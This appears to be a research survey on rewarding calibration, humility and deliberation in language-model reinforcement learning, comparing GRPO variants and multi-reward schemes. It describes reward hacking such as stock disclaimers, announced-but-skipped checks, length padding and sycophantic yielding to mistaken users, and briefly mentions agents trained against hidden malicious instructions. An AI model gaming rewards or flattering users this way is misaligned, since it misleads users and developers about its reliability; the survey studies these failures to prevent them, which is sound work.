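If a model hedges every answer, users can't tell which ones to doubt. Hedging reflects good judgement only if hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones, which developers can check. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by first searching for phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the remaining responses to the judge. But this rule also counts partly informative answers as abstentions. In one of their examples, the response correctly described a database as indexing publications in library science, but also included a statement that the model didn't know what type of database it was.

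*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this general problem linguistic reward hacking, where a response satisfies the literal wording of a scoring guide but not its purpose. For example, if a guide awards a point for acknowledging uncertainty, a model can learn to earn it by adding a stock disclaimer. One warning sign is that scores rise but human readers' preference for the responses doesn't.

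*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports that when image captioning models were trained with a judge that gave each caption a single overall score, they made fewer false claims but left out more of what was in the image, and their captions became much shorter. The paper proposes comparing individual claims with the image instead, and counting false statements and omissions separately. This method treats vague phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B" as errors when the image is clear.

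It also reduces the reward when a caption contains more than a set number of such phrases. This penalty discourages vagueness, but it applies whether or not the uncertainty is justified, so a careful description of a blurred photograph could also lose reward. For short factual answers, a stated probability is easier to score fairly because a proper scoring rule penalizes both too much doubt and too little.

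### Yielding to an objection

Deferring to someone who knows more can be good judgement, even if that person is a junior colleague. But suppose a model correctly says that the first transatlantic cable message was sent in 1858, and the user replies, "Wasn't it 1866?" Rewarding the model for yielding would teach it to switch to the wrong year. Agreeing with users even when they are mistaken is called sycophancy.

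Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether rewarding sycophancy damages calibration. Sahoo used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident language. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model. A difference at least this large would arise by chance 38% of the time, so the experiment doesn't establish that calibration collapsed.

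The result is also weak evidence about humility, because the reward favored confident agreement and the test measured the model's probabilities for the answer options without any user objecting. Sahoo suggests that the model's earlier training made it resist the reward, since it had already corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts before the new training began. We therefore can't infer from the result how a more moderate reward for deference would affect a model's answers in conversation.

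For questions with known answers, a better reward would score the model's final answer after the objection. The model would then earn the reward by changing a wrong answer or by defending a right one. Including similar numbers of correct and mistaken objections in training would also keep the model from scoring well by always giving in. If 90% of the objections were correct, a model that always gave in would be right 90% of the time without weighing any of them.

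## What does rewarding deliberation do to calibration and abstention?

A developer might reward deliberation itself so that a model weighs an objection instead of giving in. Most of the evidence, though, comes from training that makes models reason at length because this produces more correct answers. Such training has usually improved the calibration of models' stated confidence on math and science problems, but it has often made them less willing to decline questions that have no answer. The main open models in these studies learned from checked answers or examples of reasoning, with no reward for length, reflection or a judge's approval, so the results are only indirect evidence about deliberation rewards.

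### How developers get longer reasoning

| What earns the reward | What it encourages | How to earn it without better thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A correct final answer | Anything that makes a right answer more likely, including longer reasoning | Guess, or make two errors that cancel out |
| Length, or words that signal reflection | More tokens, or phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" | Repeat steps, or announce checks and not do them |
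| A judge's rating of the reasoning | Text that looks careful to the judge | Settle on an answer, then write up some alternatives to reject |

Rewarding correct answers lengthens reasoning as a by-product, because a response that works through every step of a hard problem is right more often than one that skips to the end. But the training algorithm can also lengthen responses without making them more accurate. The original version of GRPO divides each response's effect on the update by its number of tokens, so each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer is penalized a tenth as much as each token of a 100-token one. This favors long wrong answers over short ones. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues that found this bias towards longer outputs and proposed removing the division by length.

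Many models instead learn to reason through distillation, in which developers train them to reproduce reasoning written by a stronger model. A model trained this way can pick up the stronger model's phrases without its skill.

Rewarding individual steps is meant to avoid crediting every step of a response alike, but it can favor restating the question over making new inferences. Suppose the scorer gives 0.9 to a step that restates the question and 0.7 to one that risks a new inference. Restating the question then earns more, whether the developer adds or averages the scores.

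### Reasoning training weakens abstention

*AbstentionBench*, which Pan and colleagues used to test TIAR, has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, the model must work out a dog's dose from a prescription in milligrams per kilogram, without being told the dog's weight. The unanswerable math and science questions are ordinary problems with everything before the final question deleted.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, two models that learned to reason by imitation, with the chat models they were built from, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. Recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even on math and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on, although accuracy on answerable questions improved. The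 reasoning models often invented the missing information.

Tülu 3, a series of open models with a version released after each stage of training, provides some evidence on reinforcement learning too. Abstention mostly improved during supervised training and training on preferences, then got worse after RLVR on math and instruction-following, as we would expect from the plain reward.

The researchers stopped each model's reasoning at 4,000 tokens and made it answer, which could itself cause overconfident replies. If the cutoff were the main cause, a higher limit should help. Raising s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased accuracy, but recall didn't improve on one set of math problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

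The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. When the researchers counted these doubts as abstentions, recall improved but more of the abstentions were unjustified. This was especially true of s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticize itself at length. It evidently expresses doubt on answerable questions too, so rewarding visible reflection could reward doubt whether or not it was warranted.

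*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states indicate whether a problem is solvable, but the models fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, the models lack an incentive to use this information, and a different reward might provide one. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) tested this by including unanswerable math problems in training, with a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to them and 0 for anything else. On one set of unanswerable problems, refusals rose by 77 to 80 percentage points in three of four models, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell by at most 3 points. Refusals rose by only 4 points in the fourth model, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

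### Why studies disagree about confidence

Reasoning models can also state their confidence more accurately than chat models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with related chat models on six datasets. The reasoning models did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The paper prints identical results for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, so one set may be a copying error. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found similar improvements on math and science but often worse calibration on factual questions.

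The two teams tested some of the same models, which makes their disagreement easier to trace. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model; R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason by imitation; and Skywork-OR1-32B, which was also trained with reinforcement learning on math. The TriviaQA and NonambigQA results come from Yoon's team and the rest from Zeng's.

| Test | Accuracy: chat / imitation / RL | ECE: chat / imitation / RL |
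|---|---|---|
| AIME (math) | 9.7 / 65.7 / 51.3% | 0.752 / 0.240 / 0.183 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 71.8 / 72.7 / 73.8% | 0.129 / 0.042 / 0.052 |
| NonambigQA (facts) | 51.7 / 49.1 / 47.0% | 0.297 / 0.195 / 0.219 |
| FreshQA (facts) | 35.2 / 36.3 / 36.2% | 0.438 / 0.483 / 0.442 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 5.3 / 7.3 / 6.8% | 0.623 / 0.702 / 0.624 |

On AIME, much of the improvement in calibration comes from solving more problems. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this calculation, average confidence was about 85% for the chat model and 90% for the imitation model, so imitation did not lower confidence. The imitation model's confidence did distinguish correct answers from errors better, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.70 for the chat model. The model trained with reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.93 and an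 average confidence of only about 70%.

Accuracy barely changed on TriviaQA, so it can't explain the improvement there. The chat model stated about 85% or 95% confidence on more than four fifths of the questions. The imitation model used a wider range but rarely went below 55%. Confidence that high suits TriviaQA, where the imitation model gets 73% right, but is far too high for SimpleQA, where it gets 7% right. A model that never went below 55% would have an ECE of at least 0.48 on SimpleQA.

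Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on the questions each model attempted, which affects the comparison. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, the chat model declined 2,492 questions, the reasoning model trained by imitation declined 76, and the one trained with reinforcement learning declined 63. On questions all three attempted, their ECEs were fairly close, at 0.591 for the chat model, 0.640 for the imitation model and 0.600 for the reinforcement learning model. On questions that only the reasoning models attempted, they were right less than 4% of the time, and their ECEs were 0.717 and 0.653 respectively. So a good part of the reasoning models' apparently worse calibration on facts comes from their failure to abstain.

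Two details of the experiment complicate this. The prompt asked for a "best guess", so a model that declined to answer was disregarding the instruction. Both reasoning models were also built from Qwen's base model rather than its chat model, whose extra training may have taught it to say "I don't know". The reasoning models may never have learned that habit, rather than losing it through reasoning training. *AbstentionBench* avoids the second problem because its reasoning models started from the chat models. The loss is also not inevitable. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o on factual questions and left more of them unattempted.

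### More thinking does not always help

Rewarding a model for more reasoning may not make it better, even if its reasoning is useful. Yoon and colleagues interrupted models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence level. Reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned. But when the researchers added "Wait" to make the models continue past their natural stopping point, calibration didn't reliably improve.

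*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that deeper reasoning made them more overconfident, especially when their answers were wrong. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) asked models to judge how confident experts are in claims about climate and health. Reasoning models got 48.7% right, and larger reasoning budgets made their calibration worse. With a search tool, accuracy reached 89.3%. The task mostly tests whether a model knows what experts think, and longer reasoning can't supply facts the model never learned.

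Long reasoning is also often a sign that a question is hard. Zeng and colleagues found that longer responses to science questions tended to be less accurate and to state lower confidence. The length may not have caused the errors, because hard questions need more work. But if wrong answers are usually longer, a simple length bonus rewards them more on average than right ones.

### What reflective language contributes

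Yoon and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the words of reflection from its content. They had GPT-4.1 remove parts of the imitation model's reasoning on TriviaQA, then asked the imitation model for its answer and confidence again.

| Reasoning supplied | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
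| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Without the hedging phrases, the model became overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The phrases had lowered its stated confidence without helping it find its errors. Considering alternatives mattered more, since removing the alternatives harmed both calibration and discrimination. However, the edit left only the parts that supported the final answer, and anyone who reads only one side of a case is likely to become overconfident in it.

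The result fits Yaldiz and colleagues' finding that a model's choice follows its written reasoning even when that reasoning comes from another question. A reward for reflective phrases could therefore shift a model's stated confidence without making that confidence more informative. If the model was already overconfident, its ECE might even fall, and the developer could mistake this for better deliberation.

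Careful reasoning may improve calibration without a new reward. When Yoon and colleagues added three examples of careful reasoning to the prompt of the chat model GLM-4, its expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

A judge that rates reasoning would need to tell real checks from ones that are only for show. Mei and colleagues tested a related task, in which a model read an earlier chain of reasoning, looked for flaws and gave a new confidence level for the answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers didn't use the models' judgements as rewards, but if they had, training would have reinforced the mistakes in those judgements as well.

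### How GRPO creates overconfidence about uncertain outcomes

Training can also make a model overconfident when its reward is a proper scoring rule and the reasoning has no reward of its own. Bereket and Leskovec studied predictions of events that are partly random, such as the result of an experiment. The model reasons, then states the probability that the event will happen. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

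In this setting, all the responses in a GRPO group face the same outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, half the responses say 70% and the other half say 90%. The example uses the Brier score, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

| | Event happens | It doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for saying 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
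| Advantage of 90%, no division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of 90%, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Compared with the honest forecast, saying 90% gains a little when the event happens and loses four times as much when it doesn't. That imbalance makes the honest forecast score best on average. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the imbalance, because it scales each group separately and turns both differences into 1. The exaggerated forecast then earns more on average because the event usually happens. The same calculation favors 99% over 90%, and for events with less than a 50% chance it favors forecasts closer to zero.

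Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with a simple model that chose a probability for each of 20 categories. With GRPO, the model learned to state either the lowest or the highest available probability for every category, and its ECE was 0.239. Without the division by the standard deviation, ECE was 0.002. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in human cells. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was similar (67% and 68%). Two other algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation also produced well-calibrated models.

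They trained only with the logarithmic reward, but their analysis of the Brier score shows the same bias. This bias could affect RLCR whenever a model gives the same answer in every response, because the responses are then all right or all wrong. Damani and colleagues avoided it by leaving out the division.

The algorithm causes this problem, not the goals of calibration or reasoning. Bereket and Leskovec caution that even the corrected models may predict new experiments well without reasoning rigorously about uncertainty in the text they generate.

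### Length penalties

A developer who wants shorter or cheaper reasoning can subtract a small amount for every token. This counters padding, but it also makes guessing and giving up more attractive. Suppose a model can reason for 5,000 tokens and be right 60% of the time, guess in 100 tokens and be right 20% of the time, or abstain in 100 tokens. With a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, the average rewards are:

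| Response | Plain reward | Plain with penalty | Ternary reward | Ternary with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then answer | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Guess | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.60 | −0.61 |
| "I don't know" | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Without the token penalty, reasoning is the best choice under both the plain and ternary rewards. With it, guessing is best under the plain reward and abstaining is best under the ternary one. The model's knowledge is unchanged, but the penalty for reasoning now exceeds what reasoning gains over these alternatives. With a smaller penalty of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, reasoning would remain the best choice under both rewards.

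When every response in a group is wrong, their rewards may differ only because of length. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, so it can magnify even a small length penalty. Training then favors the shortest wrong response on the questions where the model has the most to learn, while a length bonus would favor the longest one.

### Stopping midway

A developer can instead decide, while the model is reasoning, whether it is worth continuing. In Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns a fixed amount in between. If abstaining earns 0.5, the model should answer only when it has at least an even chance of being right, just as under the ternary reward. But it can make that decision at any token. The method works like this:

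1. The language model writes complete solutions, and a checker marks each one right or wrong.
2. A small network, called a probe, reads the language model's internal state at each token and learns to predict whether the final answer will be right.
3. In use, the probe makes a new estimate at every token. If the estimate falls below the reward for abstaining, the response stops.

Suppose abstaining is worth 0.3. A solution starts with a 60% chance of success, but an algebra slip reduces the chance to 20%. Continuing is now worth 0.2 on average, so it is better to stop. Davidov and colleagues prove that if the estimates are exact, stopping whenever continuing is worth less than abstaining never earns less on average than finishing every response. This rule can still stop too early, because a rule that waited longer would benefit if the model noticed the slip and recovered.

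On OlympiadBench, a set of competition math problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 43% right when it answered everything. When the probe stopped 90% of its responses, 91% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the best rival method. For the smaller Phi-3-mini, accuracy rose from 16% to 64%, compared with 34% for the best rival.

Those figures are for very low coverage. If Qwen answers a tenth of the problems and gets 91% of them right, it solves about 9% of the whole set, so the method loses nearly four fifths of the right answers it could have given. A milder setting is more practical. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, stopping 10% of responses raised accuracy among the rest from about 88% to 92%, though roughly half of the stopped responses would have been right. On average, the stops came in the first half of the response, so they also saved computation.

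The probe doesn't change the language model's parameters, so, like Ni and colleagues' separate confidence network, it can withhold an answer but can't make the model reason worse. Davidov and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned to choose between answering and abstaining. The answers it chose to give were often no more accurate than if it had answered everything. The probe is limited because it learns from problems that have answers. The researchers tested it on math and on avoiding toxic text, but not on questions with missing information, where reasoning models most need a signal to stop.

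## What changes when the rewards are added together?

Developers usually combine rewards by adding them, often with a weight on each. Even if each reward is sensible alone, a reward meant for one trait can change the best policy for another. GRPO's normalization can also change how much each reward counts. Both problems can arise even when the traits are compatible.

### How one reward moves another's threshold

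The following example is an illustration, not a published experiment. Under the ternary reward, an answer with a chance p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, which puts the threshold for answering at 0.5. Now subtract the Brier score, but only from answers. If the model states its confidence honestly, its average Brier score is p(1 − p), so answering earns

2p − 1 − p(1 − p) = p² + p − 1.

The expected total reward for answering is zero when p is about 0.618. A model that is 60% sure of "1858" would average 0.2 for answering under the ternary reward alone, but −0.04 with the Brier score added, so it should now say "I don't know". Adding the Brier score to make confidence more accurate therefore also increases abstention.

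| Reward | Answering earns, on average | Abstaining earns | Answer when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary | 2p − 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| With the Brier score | p² + p − 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| With Brier and a 0.25 deliberation bonus on answers | p² + p − 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| With Brier and a length cost of 0.1 on answers | p² + p − 1.1 | 0 | 0.66 |
| With Brier, bonus and length cost | p² + p − 0.85 | 0 | 0.55 |
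| With Brier and a lower abstention reward | p² + p − 1 | −0.25 | 0.50 |

The deliberation bonus returns the threshold to 0.5 only because it happens to offset the Brier score. If the developer removed the bonus, the model should abstain more, even though the abstention reward had stayed the same. Lowering the abstention reward to −0.25 has the same effect as giving every answer an extra 0.25, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. More generally, if the Brier score has weight w, an abstention reward of −w/4 keeps the threshold at 0.5.

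That correction assumes the model states its confidence honestly. A model that always states 95% loses more reward to the Brier score, so it should answer only when p is above 0.66, or 0.57 with the lower abstention reward. An overconfident model therefore has an extra incentive to abstain early in training, which could help push it into the abstention trap. The abstention reward doesn't change which confidence is best to state once the model decides to answer.

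*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for answering questions from retrieved documents. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, and half the Brier score is subtracted from both. The confidence used in the Brier score is the average probability of the response's tokens. If abstaining earned 0 and the confidence matched the chance of being correct, answering would have a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the confidence was above 0.56.

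The abstention reward depends on the other responses in the group. The method uses the number of right and wrong answers to estimate the probability that the model's accuracy on the question is below 50%. With one right answer and five wrong ones, that probability is 94% and abstaining earns 0.44. With five right and one wrong, abstaining earns −0.44. If the model reports its confidence honestly, this would put the threshold between 0.50 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues report that their method reduced mean ECE by 30.8% across two models and three datasets.

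A calibration reward can change abstention even more when it is the only reward. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Qwen3-4B abstained on about 94% of modified HotpotQA questions after training on the Brier score alone, and on about 3% after training on correctness alone. An abstention or a deliberately wrong answer earns a perfect Brier score if the model gives it 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues saw a similar collapse into empty or trivial answers.

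### What GRPO does to a sum

Suppose a model writes two responses to a question, and each response can earn two separate rewards of 1. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71. (They divide by n − 1 when calculating the standard deviation; dividing by n gives both groups −1 and +1.) Earning both rewards therefore counts no more than earning one.

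GRPO still preserves the order of the totals within a group, so totals of 0, 1 and 2 would get three different advantages. It loses the size of the differences between groups. It also loses the information about which rewards made up each total, and *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that this happens whenever an algorithm adds rewards before normalizing them.

GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the sums across the whole batch of questions. Before rescaling, the group with totals of 0 and 1 has advantages of ±0.71, and the group with totals of 0 and 2 has ±1.41.

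Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO recovers a signal when three responses each have a total reward of 1, with the first two earning only one reward and the third earning only the other. But these two rewards are exact opposites. With equal weights, the normalized values of opposite rewards cancel, so every advantage is still zero.

The main experiments are more favorable to GDPO. In a tool-calling task, a model had to choose the right software function, fill in its arguments and follow a format. Averaged over five training runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy, but the model never learned the format. Leaving out the division can protect calibration, as Bereket and Leskovec found, but evidently it can also prevent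 a model from learning to satisfy another reward.

Liu and colleagues then trained models on math with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME:

| Model | Accuracy: untrained / GRPO / GDPO | Over the limit: untrained / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 23.1 / 29.4% | 91.5 / 10.8 / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 50.2 / 53.1% | 85.6 / 2.1 / 0.2% |
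| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 54.6 / 56.9% | 71.3 / 2.5 / 0.1% |

GDPO was more accurate than GRPO and kept more responses within the limit, so the two rewards conflicted less than they appeared to under GRPO. All three models were still less accurate than before training. Training on correctness alone might have made them more accurate, in which case the length reward reduced accuracy by more than the measured drop.

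### Correcting for variance

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already proposed the same separate normalization in *MO-GRPO*, without the rescaling across the batch. They were concerned that whichever reward varies most dominates GRPO's advantage. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with GRPO's advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. After separate normalization, both are 0.71.

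A translation experiment used one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When Llama-3.2-3B translated English into Chinese, GRPO raised the share of outputs that weren't in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%. Simple text in the wrong language scored well for readability, and the readability score varied more than the accuracy score. With MO-GRPO, the share was 5.6%. A language-model judge preferred the MO-GRPO model's translations to the original model's 71.7% of the time, compared with 33.2% for GRPO.

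Fixing the readability reward worked nearly as well. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, GRPO's share of such outputs fell to 1.2% and its win rate rose to 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO with the same penalty. Most of the damage therefore required both a bad readability reward and an algorithm that gave it too much influence.

In another experiment, one reward favored longer responses and the other favored responses close to a reference length. Training with MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when the two rewards matter equally, but equal influence is the wrong choice if one goal matters more. They suggest adding weights after normalization and leave the choice of weights to future work.

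### Correcting for correlation

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sum of the rewards and changes only what GRPO divides by. GRPO's denominator depends on how much each reward varies and on how the rewards move together. CorrGRPO's denominator depends only on the correlations, and is the square root of the sum of all entries in the rewards' correlation matrix. It equals √2 for two uncorrelated rewards and 2 for two perfectly correlated ones.

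CorrGRPO therefore doesn't fix the tie that motivated GDPO. With totals of 0 and 1, only one reward varies, so the better response is 0.5 above the mean and the denominator is 1. With totals of 0 and 2, the better response is 1 above the mean and the denominator is 2. Its advantage is 0.5 in both cases. GDPO gives a stronger signal when a response earns both rewards, while CorrGRPO discounts rewards that rise and fall together.

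CorrGRPO multiplies all of GRPO's advantages within a group by the same positive number. This can make one question count more than another, but it can't change which of the responses to a question are reinforced. If an overconfident wrong answer gives the other wrong answers a positive advantage under GRPO, their advantage stays positive under CorrGRPO.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on programming with seven rewards, for correctness, speed and other properties of the code. The largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged 51.5% on four sets of problems with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. For the three smaller models, CorrGRPO beat GRPO by 0.8 to 2.3 points, while GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other. GDPO's advantage over GRPO may therefore depend on the task.

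They also trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, a conflict closely similar to the one between helpfulness and harmlessness. On Agent Security Bench, Qwen2.5-7B completed 64.8% of ordinary tasks before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 59.8% after CorrGRPO. Its combined score for usefulness and security was 31.4% with GRPO and 47.9% with CorrGRPO. The gain for Qwen3-8B was only 1.3 points, and on another test its combined score fell slightly.

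### A calibration reward is a harder case

None of these experiments with GDPO, MO-GRPO or CorrGRPO included a calibration reward, and the formulas suggest that adding one could cause problems. Suppose that one of eight responses is right and all eight state the same confidence. The rewards are correctness (1 or 0) and minus the Brier score. The last two columns show the right response's advantage, and the middle two repeat the earlier example with two responses. All standard deviations use n in the denominator, and the GDPO figures omit the rescaling across the batch.

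| Method | Totals 0 and 1 | Totals 0 and 2 | All state 10% | All state 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| GRPO without division | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| GDPO or MO-GRPO | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 5.29 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | Enormous | 0.79 |

At 10% confidence, the Brier score penalizes the right response much more than the wrong ones. Normalizing the rewards separately makes this penalty as large as the reward for being right, so the two cancel and the model learns nothing from its one correct response. RLCR favors right answers at low confidence only because it gives correctness enough weight relative to the Brier score, and separate normalization discards that weighting. Che and colleagues also derive this condition on the weights.

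The cancellation is exact only if every response states the same confidence. If one of the wrong responses states 60% instead, the right response has an advantage of 0.24, and the six wrong responses at 10% have 0.15. Under GRPO, the right response's advantage would be 1.55.

CorrGRPO has the opposite problem. At 10% confidence, correctness and the Brier term have a correlation of −1, so the correlations add up to zero. The denominator is then the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, which makes the advantages very large. Clipping would limit the update, but the formula doesn't suit this pair of rewards.

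A developer could avoid both problems by first combining correctness and the Brier score into one RLCR reward, then normalizing that reward separately from the others. This would preserve the relationship between the two terms that makes the scoring rule work.

### Why lowering a weight may do little

If one reward hurts another, lowering its weight may have little effect unless the reduction is large. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length when training DeepSeek-R1-7B. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

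They explain that a model learns an easy reward first unless the difference in weights is very large. GRPO makes this worse because dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards cancels the weight on length when the answers are all right or all wrong.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better than simply adding it to the correctness reward. Under a plain sum, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score 1. With the condition, the short wrong answer scores 0, the long correct one scores 1, and a short correct one scores 2. With GDPO, the condition raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its untrained level. The share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%.

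A developer could likewise give a deliberation bonus only for right answers. In the threshold example, where the bonus is 0.25, the threshold would then be 0.55 instead of 0.50. But this condition wouldn't work for a calibration reward, because if the Brier score applied only to right answers, the model would do best by always stating 100% confidence. A reward for abstaining can't depend on a right answer either, because a model that abstains doesn't give an answer.

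### Weights that change during training

A fixed weight may suit one stage of training but not another. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue that once a model scores near the maximum on a reward, the remaining differences in its scores are mostly noise. Normalizing each reward separately magnifies this noise. In one of their examples, differences of 0.05 in a nearly perfect reward become advantages of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 for a real improvement in the other reward.

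SAW adjusts the weights at every step according to each reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. For example, a reward with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.09 has a coefficient of 0.1, and one with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.18 has a coefficient of 0.9. SAW would give them 10% and 90% of the weight.

The measured gains were small. On tool calling, adding SAW to GRPO raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5%, and adding it to GDPO raised accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0%. On the 3-billion-parameter model, adding SAW raised GRPO's accuracy from 36.3% to 36.4% and GDPO's from 35.6% to 36.6%. The test has about 3,300 cases, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points. GDPO alone did worse than GRPO alone on the larger model, which also suggests that its advantage isn't reliable.

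SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step, while a method that compares the rewards' gradients added 159% to 189%. He, Bi and colleagues tested SAW with only two rewards at a time.

Variation in Brier scores is a poor guide to how much a model still has to learn about calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time still scores 0.09 when it is right and 0.49 when it is wrong. SAW would keep giving weight to these differences, even though the model's stated confidence couldn't improve.

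In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) raise the weight on the calibration reward from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, on a schedule set in advance. Their method, CSR, measures confidence by how often sampled answers to the same question agree in meaning, so the model never has to state a number. A right response earns 1 plus a calibration reward equal to the share of the other responses that agree with it. A wrong response earns only a calibration reward, equal to the share that disagree with it.

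The low starting weight protects accuracy while most answers are wrong. Suppose one response is right and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The right response agrees with none of the others, so it earns 1. Each wrong response disagrees with all the others, so it earns 0.8 at the start of training but 1.2 at the end. Once the weight passes 1, training can discourage the only right answer.

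Yu and colleagues raise the weight because they expect right answers to be common by then, but that depends on the questions. On HotpotQA without supporting documents, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy after CSR training was still only 27.0%, compared with 30.8% after training on correctness alone. Averaged over four datasets, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy: correctness only / CSR | ECE: correctness only / CSR |
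|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9 / 43.0% | 0.186 / 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8 / 32.9% | 0.258 / 0.111 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.3 / 44.3% | 0.206 / 0.130 |

Calibration improved a lot, while accuracy fell by at most about two points. The correctness reward was essential, since training Llama on the calibration reward alone reduced its accuracy to about 3%. Changing the weight during training mattered much less. In a comparison on Qwen, the final ECE was 0.115 with the gradual S-shaped increase used in the main experiments, 0.118 with a constant weight and 0.125 with a linear increase. These small differences give little reason to prefer a schedule to a constant weight.

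### Has anyone rewarded all three traits?

There appears to be no published training run that rewards calibration, humility and deliberation together. The closest is by Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, who trained models to answer questions about images. Their reward adds up five terms:

- correctness, with a weight of 1;
- calibration of the answer's confidence, with a weight of 1;
- abstaining when most of the group's responses are wrong, with a weight of 0.5;
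- calibration of confidence in particular claims about the image, with a weight of 0.2;
- a cost for length, with a weight of 0.05.

No term in this sum rewards deliberation itself. The model looks again at part of the image when its confidence is below 50%, but this rule is applied after training. On the hardest part of a test for imagined objects, ECE was 0.085 with the calibration reward and 0.272 for GRPO without it. Ding and colleagues report that general ability stayed essentially unchanged.

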